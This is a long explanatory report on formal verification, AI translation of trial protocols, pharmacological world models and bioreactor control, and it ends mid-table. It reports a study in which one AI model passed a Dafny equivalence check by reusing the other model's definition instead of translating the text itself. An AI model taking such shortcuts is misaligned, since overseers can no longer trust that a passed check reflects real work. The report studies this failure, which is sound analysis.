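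Neither Lindus Health nor Yoshida's group appears to have published any results from the pilot by early December 2026, so the promised savings remain unconfirmed. Kalvaci's article recommends coded constraints, audit logs and final approval by a person, but does not mention proofs. In November 2026 Lindus announced a 25-patient trial that cost less than $1 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Lindus Ran a Real Phase 2a Trial for $1M* (2026) disputes how much money that saved, and in any case the announcement was about the cost of running a trial.

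### Two translations of the same text

AI could do much of the translation, but people would need a way to detect its mistakes. One way is to have two models translate the same text separately, then compare the results. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this on the eligibility criteria of 96 trials, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

One model, the specifier, translated the text literally into a formal definition of eligibility. The other, the implementer, wrote a program to decide eligibility based on what the text was meant to achieve. The implementer was given the names of the variables in the specifier's definition, such as age, but not the limits. Dafny then tried to prove that the program and the definition gave the same answer for every possible patient. Maji included only numeric criteria, which should be the easiest to translate.

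| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | One missed criteria that the other included | Contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

The percentages exclude a few technical failures. The first row is the control, in which the same model did both jobs, and the last row is the strongest pair that Maji tested. For one trial, one translation required patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18. For another, the two translations differed only on whether 18-year-olds could take part.

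Agreement fell quickly as the number of numeric limits rose. In the control, the two versions agreed on 79% of documents with one to three limits, 53% of those with four to seven, and 15% of those with eight or more. The first two figures are roughly what one would expect if the versions matched on each limit 89% of the time. At that rate, they would fully agree on only about one in ten documents with 20 limits. Even at 99%, they would disagree on at least one limit in almost a fifth of such documents.

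In one of the cases that passed, the implementer had found no numeric limits in the text, so its program ran the specifier's definition and returned the result. Dafny accepted this because it was comparing the definition with itself. Maji caught the shortcut with a separate check, and no longer counting the case as a pass lowered agreement for that pair from 14.3% to 13.2%. In another case that passed, no patient could have met the agreed criteria.

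Maji had also given both models the same ready-made list of limits, and 50 of 52 documents passed Dafny's check on the first attempt. Any mistake in the list would have gone into both versions of the code. Passing the check shows that the two versions match. It is evidence about the English text only if the models read that text independently, and even then both may have misread it in the same way.

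The percentages are a poor measure of how often AI mistranslates protocols. Maji had no correct translations to compare with, so nobody can tell which model was wrong when they disagreed. Some disagreement came from the instructions, which told one model to read literally and the other to interpret. The models also had only one attempt, so they could not correct a program that Dafny rejected.

All the models were small or older, and well behind the best available in November 2026. The newer pair agreed less often than the control, but Maji tested only one such pair and could not determine why. Leading models might do much better, especially if they could discuss their differences. Running the models for the whole experiment cost about $5, so someone could easily repeat it with better models and the same instructions.

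### How well AI designs trials

Translating a poor protocol accurately does not improve it, so it also matters whether AI can propose good ones. Tang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5, o3, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick on 617 early cancer trials. Each model had to choose a statistical method for finding the right dose, or classify the trial as not needing one. The table gives the average scores of the five models.

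| Information the models received | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background and aims of the trial | 43.6% | 22.5% |
| Also details such as the observation window | 61.4% | 30.7% |
| Also facts that had to be inferred from the protocol | 80.6% | 53.1% |
| Background, details and an expert decision tree, but no inferred facts | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| All of the above | 86.8% | 72.8% |

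Balanced accuracy gives every type of design equal weight, however rare it is. This matters because one standard type is the right answer for 425 of the 617 trials. A program that always chose it would be right 69% of the time, which is higher than the models' average accuracy in the first two rows. The best single result was 95.5% accuracy, from Claude Opus 5 with all the information.

The models had most trouble with facts that the protocols left unstated, especially whether side effects might appear too late to inform the next dose. A translator has to fill the same kind of gap in a stopping rule. The answer key was hard to get right too. Experts rechecked 51 trials that at first seemed to need a drug-combination design and moved 31 of them to single-drug designs. The key also follows the decision tree that the models received in the last two rows, so those scores partly measure how well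 a model follows one team's method.

*ClinicalReTrial* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI a more open-ended task: rewriting the protocols of 60 failed trials to make them more likely to succeed. The system was based on GPT-4o-mini and cost an average of 16 cents per protocol. After the rewrites, 34 of the 60 trials counted as predicted successes, and the average predicted chance of success rose from 70.5% to 77.9%.

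The redesigned trials were scored by a second program, trained on past trials to predict success, and no one ran them. When this program compares a successful trial with a failed one, it ranks the successful one higher about 66–75% of the time, depending on the cause of failure. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the 20 drugs that had failed for lack of effect, the program gave the original protocols an average success probability of 82%, and a redesign needed only 85% to pass. Sixteen passed. No protocol can make an ineffective drug work, so some of these passes may be prediction errors.

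A redesign can also raise a trial's predicted score by changing the question the trial answers. Xing and colleagues compare one AI redesign with the trial Novo Nordisk ran after an earlier trial of its diabetes drug liraglutide recruited too few patients. The later trial, which succeeded, treated patients for 26 weeks instead of 260 and enrolled people who were already taking insulin. The AI made similar changes. But the original trial was for people at an early stage of diabetes, and the later one could not show how the drug would work for them over five years. A specification that required only a high chance of success would have allowed the change.

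Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), from AstraZeneca, Nvidia, the research company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine, rank this kind of work as risky. In *VITAL*, they propose a score for deciding how thoroughly to test an AI system. They start with a number from 1 to 10 for how much the system does on its own, then multiply it by factors for how hard its decisions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand, and how much they affect patients. They applied the score to four uses of AI in drug development.

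| Use | Score | Risk category |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing hospitals for a trial | 6.9 | Moderate |
| Studying a disease and its existing treatments | 10.0 | High |
| Rescuing a trial that recruits too slowly | 11.7 | High |
| Weighing alternative trial designs | 30.4 | Very high |

Trial design starts with a risk score of 9 because the system must balance competing aims, and each of the three factors is 1.5. Burugupalli and colleagues chose these factors for illustration. With lower factors, the score fell to 17.6, rated "high", but trial design remained the riskiest of the four uses. The researchers warn that a design's power calculation can be valid while the recommendation is unsuitable, because the system wrongly weighted cost, speed or the burden on patients. Those weights are value judgements, and the researchers want the system to show when different weights would change its recommendation.

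### Whether a proof only moves the error

The wrong observation window and the impossible eligibility criteria illustrate a common objection to formal proof, that it moves the error into the specification. A certificate could make the problem worse if people trusted it and read the protocol less carefully.

Supporters of formal methods can reply that the same error can occur without a formal specification, since somebody has to interpret "within the past five years" either way. Staff at different hospitals may interpret an English protocol differently without anyone noticing. A formal specification has one explicit interpretation, which other people can inspect, compare with alternatives and reuse.

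There is some evidence that comparison works. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) describes a method that has AI turn one medical policy into several working programs, runs them on simulated cases, and traces any differences in their results to ambiguous wording. When that wording was repaired in two policies on diabetic kidney disease, the programs generated from them gave much more consistent results. *Automatic Generation of Executable BPMN Models from Medical Guidelines* (2026) describes a similar test that checks whether AI-generated programs and one built by people make the same decisions for 1,000 artificial patients.

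A trial's designers could do the same with the diabetes criterion by running both readings of "within the past five years" on a hospital's records. If one admits 400 patients and the other 150, they will know before the trial opens that the wording needs fixing. They would need to write each reading in a form a computer can run, but they wouldn't need a proof. The comparison would miss any mistake common to all the versions.

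Inspection is harder, because few doctors can read 360 lines of logic. Existing methods can be costly and too complex for medical experts, so in *Correctness-by-DSL*, Meacham, Fraser and colleagues worked with medical professionals to create a simpler formal language for treating chronic kidney disease. Reuse also has a drawback. If 20 trials share one definition of diabetes, 20 teams have a chance to find a mistake in it, but the mistake affects all 20 trials until someone does.

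The reply is convincing for thresholds, time windows and schedules, because researchers who compare two versions can usually tell which one they meant. It is weaker for the choice of endpoint or control group, because researchers may understand the alternatives and still disagree about which is right.

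## How well models of the human body predict what a drug will do

A verifier cannot learn how patients will react to a drug from the protocol alone, even if it is perfectly translated. A limit on Type I error does not require that information, but a guarantee that a dose is safe, or that it is the best of several, requires a world model that includes the patient's body. Pharmacologists have built models of the body for decades, from single equations to simulations of whole organs. These models are generally good at predicting how much of a drug is in the blood, and less good at predicting its effect on a disease or a healthy organ.

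### Drug concentration

The simplest model treats the body as one well-stirred tank. Suppose a patient receives an injection of *D* milligrams, which spreads through a volume of *V* litres, and the kidneys and liver remove the drug from *CL* litres every hour. The concentration after *t* hours is then

$$C(t) = \frac{D}{V}\, e^{-(CL/V)\,t}$$

If a nurse injects 1,000 milligrams of an antibiotic and *V* is 25 litres, the concentration starts at 40 milligrams per litre. The table shows how much is left after eight hours, when the next dose is due, in three patients who clear the drug at different speeds.

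| Clearance (litres per hour) | Time for the concentration to halve | Concentration after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.9 hours | 18 mg/L |
| 5 | 3.5 hours | 8.1 mg/L |
| 10 | 1.7 hours | 1.6 mg/L |

If the antibiotic works only above 4 mg/L, the patient in the last row has too little of it for about the last two hours. In the first patient, the drug builds up with repeated doses and may become toxic.

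The equation describes many drugs well, but doctors do not know a new patient's clearance in advance. They can estimate it from facts such as weight and kidney function, using a model based on earlier patients. *Predictive accuracy of population meropenem models in critically ill pneumonia patients* compares five such models for one antibiotic. Their median error was 25–33% before they used any blood measurements from the patient, and fell to 7–14% after researchers adjusted them to those measurements.

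Researchers have not agreed on how accurate these models must be. According to *External Evaluation of Population Pharmacokinetic Models of Cabotegravir*, which tests models of an HIV drug, they commonly accept a median error below 30–35%. Most of the antibiotic models would meet this standard even without blood samples. But half of all predictions have errors larger than the median, so a guarantee for nearly every patient would need a much wider margin.

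### Organs and disease mechanisms

Physiologically based pharmacokinetic models replace the single tank with a network of organs, each with its own size, blood flow and enzymes. Researchers use them to predict drug concentrations that nobody has measured yet, such as when a drug is first given to people or when it is taken with food. The most common standard, according to *Predicting Food–Drug Interactions between Piperine and CYP3A4 Substrate Drugs Using PBPK Modeling*, is that the prediction should be between 0.5 and 2 times the observed value. A prediction of 10 mg/L therefore passes if the observed value is between 5 and 20 mg/L.

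*Food Effects on Oral Drug Absorption* reports the accuracy of 48 predictions about the effect of food. Of these, 36 were within a factor of two and 23 were within 25%. An error of a factor of two may do no harm when a drug's toxic dose is far above its effective dose, but when the two doses are close, the quarter of predictions that missed by more than that would have been badly wrong.

Before human data exist, modellers often check their methods on animals. In one example in *Predicting Oral Drug Absorption*, researchers predicted the concentrations of a new drug in rats and dogs to within a factor of two, then built a human version of the model in the same way. The human version works only if people process the drug much as the model assumes.

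Quantitative systems pharmacology adds equations for what the drug does to cells and the disease. *A mechanistic quantitative systems pharmacology framework for glucosamine sulfate in knee osteoarthritis* simulates 500 patients for three years. In the simulation, the gap between the knee bones narrows by a median of 0.45 mm on a placebo and 0.25 mm on glucosamine. Patients vary so much that the 90% prediction range for the placebo group is about ten times as wide as the drug's typical benefit.

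The glucosamine model reproduces the results of two real trials, but the researchers had used the same trials to set its parameters. It also predicts that 98% of patients benefit, although real trials have had conflicting results on whether glucosamine works. If researchers write equations in which a drug protects cartilage, nearly every simulated patient will benefit, so the simulation cannot test whether the drug protects cartilage.

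Models of this kind do better when they are used to compare similar drugs for a known type of harm. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of five migraine drugs in 285 virtual patients. The software, DILIsym, used laboratory data on three ways drugs damage liver cells. It predicted liver injury from telcagepant, whose development had ended for that reason, and a lower risk from four newer drugs. Trials supported the prediction, though some of that evidence predated its publication. The FDA has since approved all four newer drugs.

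### Virtual patients and digital twins

A virtual patient is one run of a model with one set of values, such as organ size and drug clearance. Researchers can create thousands by varying those values, then discard the implausible ones. In *Leveraging quantitative systems pharmacology modeling for elranatamab regimen optimization*, a team studying a blood cancer drug started with 10,000 random sets of values and selected about 120 at a time, so that each group's average results matched those of real trials.

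A group of virtual patients selected in this way will match the trials used to select it, so only new data can test it. In 2010, Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues wrote in *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control* that no one had fully shown virtual patients to be independent of the data used to create them. Tests on separate data are now more common. Balmus and colleagues describe a model of high blood pressure in the lungs that researchers fitted to five trials and checked against a sixth. They also describe a simulated hepatitis B trial with 32,000 virtual patients. The simulation correctly showed that patients with less viral protein at the start responded better, but the number of patients who cleared the protein differed from the real study.

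Strictly speaking, a digital twin is a model of one person that researchers keep updating with new measurements and use to guide treatment. Balmus and colleagues found no virtual drug trial that used such twins. Many models called digital twins fit a patient at only one point in time.

The most demanding test of a model is to publish its prediction before the real trial's results are published. *Modélisation in silico et prédiction du risque cardiovasculaire* (Angoulvant and Bejan Angoulvant, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with SIRIUS, a virtual trial of the cholesterol drug inclisiran. The model simulates cholesterol in the blood, how drugs affect it, and the growth and rupture of fatty deposits in the arteries. Each of 204,691 virtual patients receives both the drug and a placebo in separate runs, which is impossible in a real trial. The model predicts that inclisiran will reduce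 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 25% over five years. The large number of virtual patients makes this figure look precise but does not correct any error in the model's equations.

Part of the model has already predicted a trial result accurately. After recalibrating it for another drug, enlicitide, the researchers predicted a 54.5% reduction in LDL cholesterol before the trial results came out. The trial found a 55.8% reduction. This is impressive, but the researchers already had data on related drugs, and enlicitide acts most directly on cholesterol, while heart attacks depend on many other factors as well.

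The main SIRIUS prediction is still unconfirmed. HCPLive's *Inclisiran Reduces Cardiovascular Events in ORION-4 Outcomes Trial* (2026) reported in November that inclisiran had significantly reduced cardiovascular events in a real trial of 16,124 people, but Novartis, which sells the drug, will not publish the size of the effect until 2027. The direction of the effect was fairly easy to predict because trials of other drugs that block the same protein had already shown a benefit. Even the full results will not test the prediction exactly, since ORION-4 counts urgent operations to reopen arteries and SIRIUS does not. Novartis also sponsored SIRIUS, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *In Silico Study Assessing the Impact of Inclisiran*, so an independent comparison would be useful.

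### The type 1 diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages their organs over years, and too much can put them in a coma within hours. An artificial pancreas is a glucose sensor and an insulin pump connected by a program that sets the insulin dose.

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built a simulator, UVA/Padova, to test insulin controllers, the programs that decide how much insulin a pump delivers. It models how the gut absorbs a meal, how glucose moves through the body and how insulin acts, along with the errors of the sensor and pump. It includes 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. In 2008 the FDA accepted it in place of animal tests for these controllers, so a developer with good simulation results could move straight to testing in people. Balmus and colleagues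 report that six controllers have since advanced to clinical practice.

*Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, reports that a developer can simulate a day of treatment in less than two seconds. It also warns that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in people. Simulation is mainly useful for ruling out bad controllers and testing situations that would be dangerous for real patients.

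The simulator also had a significant gap for years after FDA accepted it, even though specialists used it widely. People's response to insulin changes during the day, and glucose often rises around dawn. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions left out these changes, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version added them. A proof based on either earlier version would have had the same gap.

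Several features make diabetes unusually suitable for modelling. Doctors mainly need to control one quantity, blood glucose, and they know which levels are dangerous. A sensor measures it every few minutes and an insulin pump can respond straight away, so the model only has to predict the next few hours reasonably well. Scientists have also studied glucose and insulin for decades. If a prediction is wrong, the next readings usually show it in time to act, for example by stopping the pump or eating sugar.

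Measurements can also improve the model of each individual. Balmus and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 72 people with diabetes used simulations based on their own glucose, insulin and meal records. Those who could try out changes on their digital twin spent more time in the healthy glucose range.

### Proofs about insulin controllers

Researchers have applied formal methods to this problem for about a decade. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017) describes software that chose a controller's settings and calculated the largest meal the controller could handle without glucose reaching an unsafe level. The analysis covered only one meal. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) applies similar methods to digital controllers and a patient model with nine variables,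 and gives a 99% confidence interval for the probability that glucose stays at a safe level.

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, proved a stronger result about a simpler model. Their controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre at all times, without anyone telling it about meals. Their model has three variables: glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed action of insulin on the body. The equation for glucose is

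$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -S_G\,G - X\,(G + G_b) + D$$

where *G* is the difference from the person's resting level *G_b*, *S_G* is the body's own tendency to return to that level, *X* is the action of insulin, and *D* is the glucose arriving from food.

The proof shows that glucose cannot rise above 180 or fall below 70. At 180, the controller calls for the maximum insulin action. If meals never raise glucose by more than, say, 3.6 units a minute, an insulin action above 3.6/180, or 0.02, is enough to make it fall. At 70, the pump is off, and the body's own tendency to raise glucose must outweigh the effect of the remaining insulin. Other conditions ensure that insulin levels can rise and fall quickly enough. The result holds for every patient and every meal within the stated ranges.

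Singh and colleagues then tried the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 variables. The table compares the results.

| Test | Simulations or virtual patients | Average time above 180 | Time below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable model, with varied patients and meals | 300 simulations | 0% | 0% |
| 13-variable simulator, no meals | 6 patients | 0.35% | 0% |
| 13-variable simulator, three meals a day | 6 patients | 6.6% | 0% |

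With meals, glucose in the detailed simulator was above the guaranteed limit for an average of about 95 minutes a day, so the guarantee made for the three-variable model did not hold there. The meals were no larger than in the earlier tests, so the difference probably comes from features of the simulator that the simpler model lacks. The controller still did well by the ordinary medical standard of at least 70% of readings in range, and it never let glucose fall too low, which is more dangerous than letting it rise too high.

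The proof also depends on a statistical assumption that will sometimes be false, even if the three equations are right. The sensor measures only glucose, so a program must estimate the other two variables. The theorem requires the errors in these estimates to stay within fixed limits, which Singh and colleagues set at three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in 370 will exceed the limits.

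### Heart-rhythm models

Some drugs block the channels through which charged particles pass in and out of heart cells. This disturbs the heart's electrical activity and can cause a dangerous rhythm called torsade de pointes. The CiPA initiative, which FDA supports, promotes using computer models of human heart cells to predict this risk. Laboratory staff measure how strongly a drug blocks several kinds of channel, and the model calculates the effect on the heartbeat.

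Balmus and colleagues describe a 2017 study that simulated the effects of 62 drugs and other compounds on 1,213 virtual heart cells with different electrical properties. The simulations identified the risky compounds with 89% accuracy, compared with 75% for experiments on rabbit hearts. As with diabetes, researchers knew what kind of harm to look for and could measure the main inputs directly.

An accuracy of 89% means about seven mistakes in 62. That is accurate enough to help decide which drugs to study further, but not to support a claim that a particular drug's risk is one in a million. The models also cover only the heart, so a drug that passes could still damage the liver. Predicting benefit seems harder than predicting this kind of harm. Another simulation, of patients with an irregular heartbeat, was 70% accurate in predicting who would respond to treatment.

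### Three trials that went wrong

Some of the worst accidents in clinical trials happened because a drug caused harm in a way that earlier studies had not revealed. A proof based on those studies would probably have certified the trial as safe.

In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Within hours all six were critically ill, with a massive immune reaction and failing organs. They survived, some with lasting injuries. Researchers later found that an important group of T cells in the monkeys lacks the molecule that the antibody activates, which probably explains the difference.

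A world model based on the monkey data would have allowed the dose with a very large safety margin. A different model might have rejected it. If *C* is the concentration of an antibody and *K* is the concentration at which half of its targets are occupied, then

$$\text{share of targets occupied} = \frac{C}{C + K}$$

The dose for a 70-kilogram man was 7 milligrams, which gives a concentration of roughly 16 nanomoles per litre in about 3 litres of blood plasma. *K* was about 2 nanomoles per litre, so the first dose would have occupied nearly 90% of the targets. A specification that limited occupancy to 10% would have ruled out that dose. This calculation needs no AI or formal proof, but someone has to realise that occupancy is what needs limiting. After the accident, European regulators recommended basing first doses of such drugs on the smallest dose expected to have any effect.

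In January 2016, six healthy male volunteers in Rennes, France, began taking 50 milligrams a day of BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme involved in pain and mood. Earlier groups had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and daily doses of up to 20 milligrams for ten days, without serious harm. One of the six men fell ill after his fifth dose and later died, and others developed neurological symptoms.

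A model of BIA 10-2474's target enzyme would have given little warning of the injuries. Other companies had tested drugs against the same enzyme without comparable harm. Much lower doses of BIA 10-2474 already blocked the enzyme almost completely, so the model would have predicted little further effect from a higher dose. Later laboratory work found that the drug also blocks several other enzymes that process fats. Nobody has proved that this caused the injuries, but if it did, the certificate would not have covered the enzymes responsible.

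In 1993, 15 patients with hepatitis B began a planned six-month trial of the drug fialuridine. After about two months, some developed liver failure. Five died, and two others survived only after liver transplants. The drug had damaged mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy. Animal tests had not revealed the danger, probably in part because human mitochondria take up the drug more readily than those of rodents. Earlier human trials had lasted only two to four weeks.

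A guarantee based on those studies would have had to assume that the effects of six months of treatment could be extrapolated from those of one month. Scientists have since learned how important damage to mitochondria is, so current liver models such as DILIsym include it. These models might predict harm from a similar drug if laboratory tests ran long enough to detect the damage.

These trials are famous partly because such disasters are rare, so they do not show how often models miss a danger, but they do suggest another use for formal checks. The London volunteers received TGN1412 about ten minutes apart, so all six had the drug before anyone became seriously ill. In Rennes, the other men received another dose the morning after the first man went to hospital. A verifier could confirm that a protocol requires a long enough wait between volunteers and stops all dosing when one of them is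 admitted to hospital. Such rules would limit how many people a dangerous drug could injure, whatever made it dangerous. They would have helped less with fialuridine, because the harm took weeks to appear.

### How model error changes a guarantee

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and there is a probability *m* that the model omits something decisive. In that second case the proof gives no protection, so harm could be certain. The overall limit is

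$$P(\text{harm}) \le (1-m)\,\varepsilon + m$$

If ε is one in a million and *m* is 5%, the limit is 5.0001%. Lowering ε to one in a billion would make almost no difference. If only one in ten such omissions led to harm, the risk would be about 0.5%, which is still 5,000 times the certified one in a million.

The proof can still be worth having. If the risk from causes inside the model would otherwise have been 2%, the proof lowers the limit on overall risk from about 7% to 5%. But people who see only the number on the certificate would think the drug was far safer than anyone has shown.

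It is hard to show that *m* is small. Even if a type of model had predicted the important effects of every drug it was tried on, it would take about 60 drugs to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a decisive omission is below 5%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million drugs, far more than have ever reached human trials. A long record might still be weak evidence about a drug that works in a new way.

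### The dispute about proofs in biology

Sceptics argue that problems like these are unavoidable. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that biology has nothing like "complete symbolic rule sets" from which to derive proofs, and that even if it did, software would struggle to get accurate enough data on the starting conditions. The software-testing specialist Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal for proofs about biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists still do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

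This argument is convincing against proofs that cover everything a drug might do, but less so against narrower claims. Scientists can calculate how quickly an antibiotic leaves the blood, or build a useful insulin controller, without a complete theory of the body. Dalrymple's requirement that scientists already understand a phenomenon in outline is meant to select such cases.

One supporter of formal methods replied to Dickson's essay that engineers can design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to verify existing ones. People can redesign an insulin pump or a dosing schedule to make it easier to verify, but they can't redesign the human body. The supporter also correctly predicted that AI would be as good at proving theorems as someone with a PhD by 2026, but better proofs do not correct a wrong model.

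Proponents can also reply that a wider world model or a safety margin can allow for errors. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an insulin controller with such a margin. A model learned from data predicts the glucose level that would follow each possible dose, and the controller avoids doses whose predicted level falls outside limits stricter than the medical ones. The stricter limits leave room for prediction errors.

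The table shows how much room such a margin leaves if true glucose must stay between 70 and 180 and predictions can be wrong by a fixed amount in either direction.

| Largest prediction error | Predicted glucose the controller can allow |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80 to 170 |
| 30 | 100 to 150 |
| 50 | 120 to 130 |
| 60 | None |

The controller can choose from a wide range of doses when the error is 10, but when the error is 60, no dose passes, not even zero insulin, so the guarantee is useless to someone who needs treatment. Engineers working on automatic anaesthesia have also tried to make safe controllers less cautious, as the title of *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) indicates.

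The same reply fails more completely for a new drug. To cover the TGN1412 case, the world model would have had to include the possibility of a violent immune reaction in people that did not occur in monkeys. But if the model includes every reaction that science cannot yet exclude, serious harm is possible at almost any dose. The only plan that passes is to give the drug to no one, which prevents researchers from finding out whether it is safe.

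Better models would reduce this problem, and AI is already helping to build them. In the migraine study, researchers used machine learning to estimate how the body would process two of the five drugs. AI might also identify dangers that people overlook, such as other enzymes a drug could block. A laboratory could test for these before the first volunteer takes the drug, and the model could then include the results. Progress will probably be slowest for the newest kinds of treatment. Participants at a 2025 meeting of about 40 experts, described in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Regulating AI and computational models in clinical trials*, noted that there is little data on which to base models of cell and gene therapies.

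Dalrymple's other safeguard, monitoring during use, works better for some treatments than for others. In an artificial pancreas, the monitor can detect a problem within minutes and stop the pump. In the fialuridine trial, doctors stopped the drug when they recognised the danger, but some patients' livers continued to fail.

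## Modelling cell cultures and certifying their control

A tank of cells is easier to model than a patient. Engineers choose the cells, control what enters the tank, and can repeat the same run many times. Conservation of mass also means that any glucose that enters the tank must leave with the outflow, stay in the liquid or go into the cells. Most of the uncertainty is about what the cells do.

### The standard model

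Engineers write this bookkeeping as mass balances, equations that track what enters, leaves, forms and disappears. The simplest case is a perfusion culture, in which pumps continuously replace the liquid while a filter keeps the cells in the tank. Let *X* be the number of living cells per litre, and let *G*, *L* and *P* be the concentrations of glucose, lactate and product. If the pumps replace a share *D* of the tank's volume each day, then

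$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dX}{dt} &= (\mu - k - b)\,X \\
\frac{dG}{dt} &= D\,(G_f - G) - qX \\
\frac{dL}{dt} &= q_L X - D L \\
\frac{dP}{dt} &= q_P X - D P
\end{aligned}$$

Cells grow at rate μ and die at rate *k*, and operators remove a share *b* of them each day to prevent overcrowding. *G_f* is the glucose concentration in the fresh liquid. Each cell takes up glucose at rate *q* and releases lactate and product at rates *q_L* and *q_P*. Banner and colleagues' tanks had no outflow and received separate feeds, so their volume changed, but the same mass-balance method applies.

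The growth rate usually comes from an equation that the French biologist Jacques Monod fitted to bacteria in the 1940s:

$$\mu = \mu_{\max}\,\frac{G}{K + G}$$

The growth rate rises with glucose but levels off near a maximum, μ_max. *K* is the glucose concentration at which cells grow at half that maximum. If *K* were 0.2 grams per litre, cells would grow at 83% of the maximum with 1 gram per litre of glucose and at 97% with 6 grams. Extra glucose in that range hardly speeds up growth but increases glycation of the product.

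A cell needs some glucose to multiply and some to stay alive. Modellers often write its uptake rate as *q* = μ/*Y* + *m*, where μ is the growth rate, *Y* is the number of new cells per gram of glucose, and *m* is the rate at which a cell uses glucose to stay alive. They may add a second nutrient, or a factor that slows growth as lactate builds up, but each addition brings new constants to estimate from data.

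The mass balances would hold even if Monod's equation were wrong. The equation describes a pattern, not what happens inside a cell, so it doesn't explain why one of Banner and colleagues' tanks stalled. A proof that relies only on the mass balances and measured limits for *q* is therefore much safer than one that relies on the whole model.

### What operators can see

Operators can measure temperature, acidity and oxygen directly, but they have to infer most other quantities or wait for measurements. A soft sensor is a program that estimates one quantity from measurements of others, such as the statistical model used with Banner and colleagues' laser probe. Some plants estimate the number of living cells with an electrical probe, because cells with intact membranes store charge.

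*Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) describes an AI soft sensor that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a simulated industrial fermentation. Such sensors could save money by replacing some laboratory tests, which are slow and can give inconsistent results. But penicillin comes from a mould, and a simulated tank is usually more predictable than a real one, so success in this simulation would not show that a similar sensor works for antibodies.

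Laboratory results on product quality still arrive last, sometimes too late to correct the batch. Makers of stem cells have a similar problem. Innovate UK Business Connect's *AI-Driven Process Analytical Technology for Real-Time Monitoring of iPSC Aggregate Growth* reports that they often judge a culture by looking at it under a microscope once every 24 hours, and describes an AI system that analyses images of the culture instead.

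Labman Automation is working with British and Canadian partners on a 20-month project, supported by a $2 million grant, to sample cultures automatically and send live readings of yield and quality to a controller. If the project succeeds, a controller could respond to some quality problems during a run, and a monitor could check some of the assumptions that now go untested until the run ends.

### How far ahead the models can predict

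A mechanistic model consists of equations like those above. A data-driven model, such as a neural network trained on past runs, learns patterns without them. It may predict similar runs well, but nothing stops it from predicting that glucose will rise when nobody has added any. Hybrid models keep the mass balances and use a network only for the rates that biologists can't derive, such as *q*. This rules out physically impossible forecasts, though the network can still get the rates wrong.

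The accuracy of any of these models depends on how far ahead it predicts. Suppose a model uses a growth rate of 0.6 per day, which means that cells multiply 67-fold in a week. If the true rate is 10% lower, they multiply only 44-fold, and the model overestimates their number by about half. If staff count the cells every day and reset the model to the measured number, the same mistake in the growth rate causes an error of only about 6% by the next count. A controller that needs predictions only a few hours ahead can therefore use a much less accurate model than a planner predicting the final yield on the first day.

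A model that is accurate for a small tank may also not be accurate for a large one. The equations assume that the liquid is perfectly mixed, with the same glucose level everywhere, which is a fair approximation for 5 litres. A 5,000-litre tank of the same shape has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the surface area, so it is harder to cool. It also takes longer to mix, so cells near the feed pipe may be exposed to far more glucose than cells elsewhere, even when the average level is right.

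This is one reason companies need trial batches when they move a process to a factory. For its golden-batch system, HASH suggests adding equations for heat transfer and mixing time to the world model. These equations would help with the physics of a larger tank, but engineers would still need to measure how the cells respond to uneven conditions.

A new cell line raises the same problem, since its cells may grow and consume nutrients at different rates. The equations keep their form, but engineers must estimate the constants again. The table shows how much engineers can conclude if glucose uptake in every batch so far has stayed within a range they fixed in advance.

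| Past batches, all within the range | Largest share of future batches likely to fall outside it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A manufacturer that makes 50 batches a year would need about six years to reach the last row. That is slow but possible, whereas no company could test a world model on 299 new drugs of the same kind. The calculation assumes that future batches resemble past ones, so the count may have to start again if the manufacturer changes the cell line or the tank size.

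### A guarantee for glucose

Suppose a perfusion tank holds 20 billion cells per litre. The pumps replace one tank volume a day with liquid that contains 8 grams of glucose per litre. The engineers know only that each billion cells take up between 0.15 and 0.30 grams of glucose a day. They want glucose to stay between 1 and 6 grams per litre.

With these numbers, the cells remove 3 to 6 grams of glucose per litre per day. The glucose equation then gives the rates of change at the two limits, in grams per litre per day.

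| Glucose level | Net gain from the flow | Loss to the cells | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
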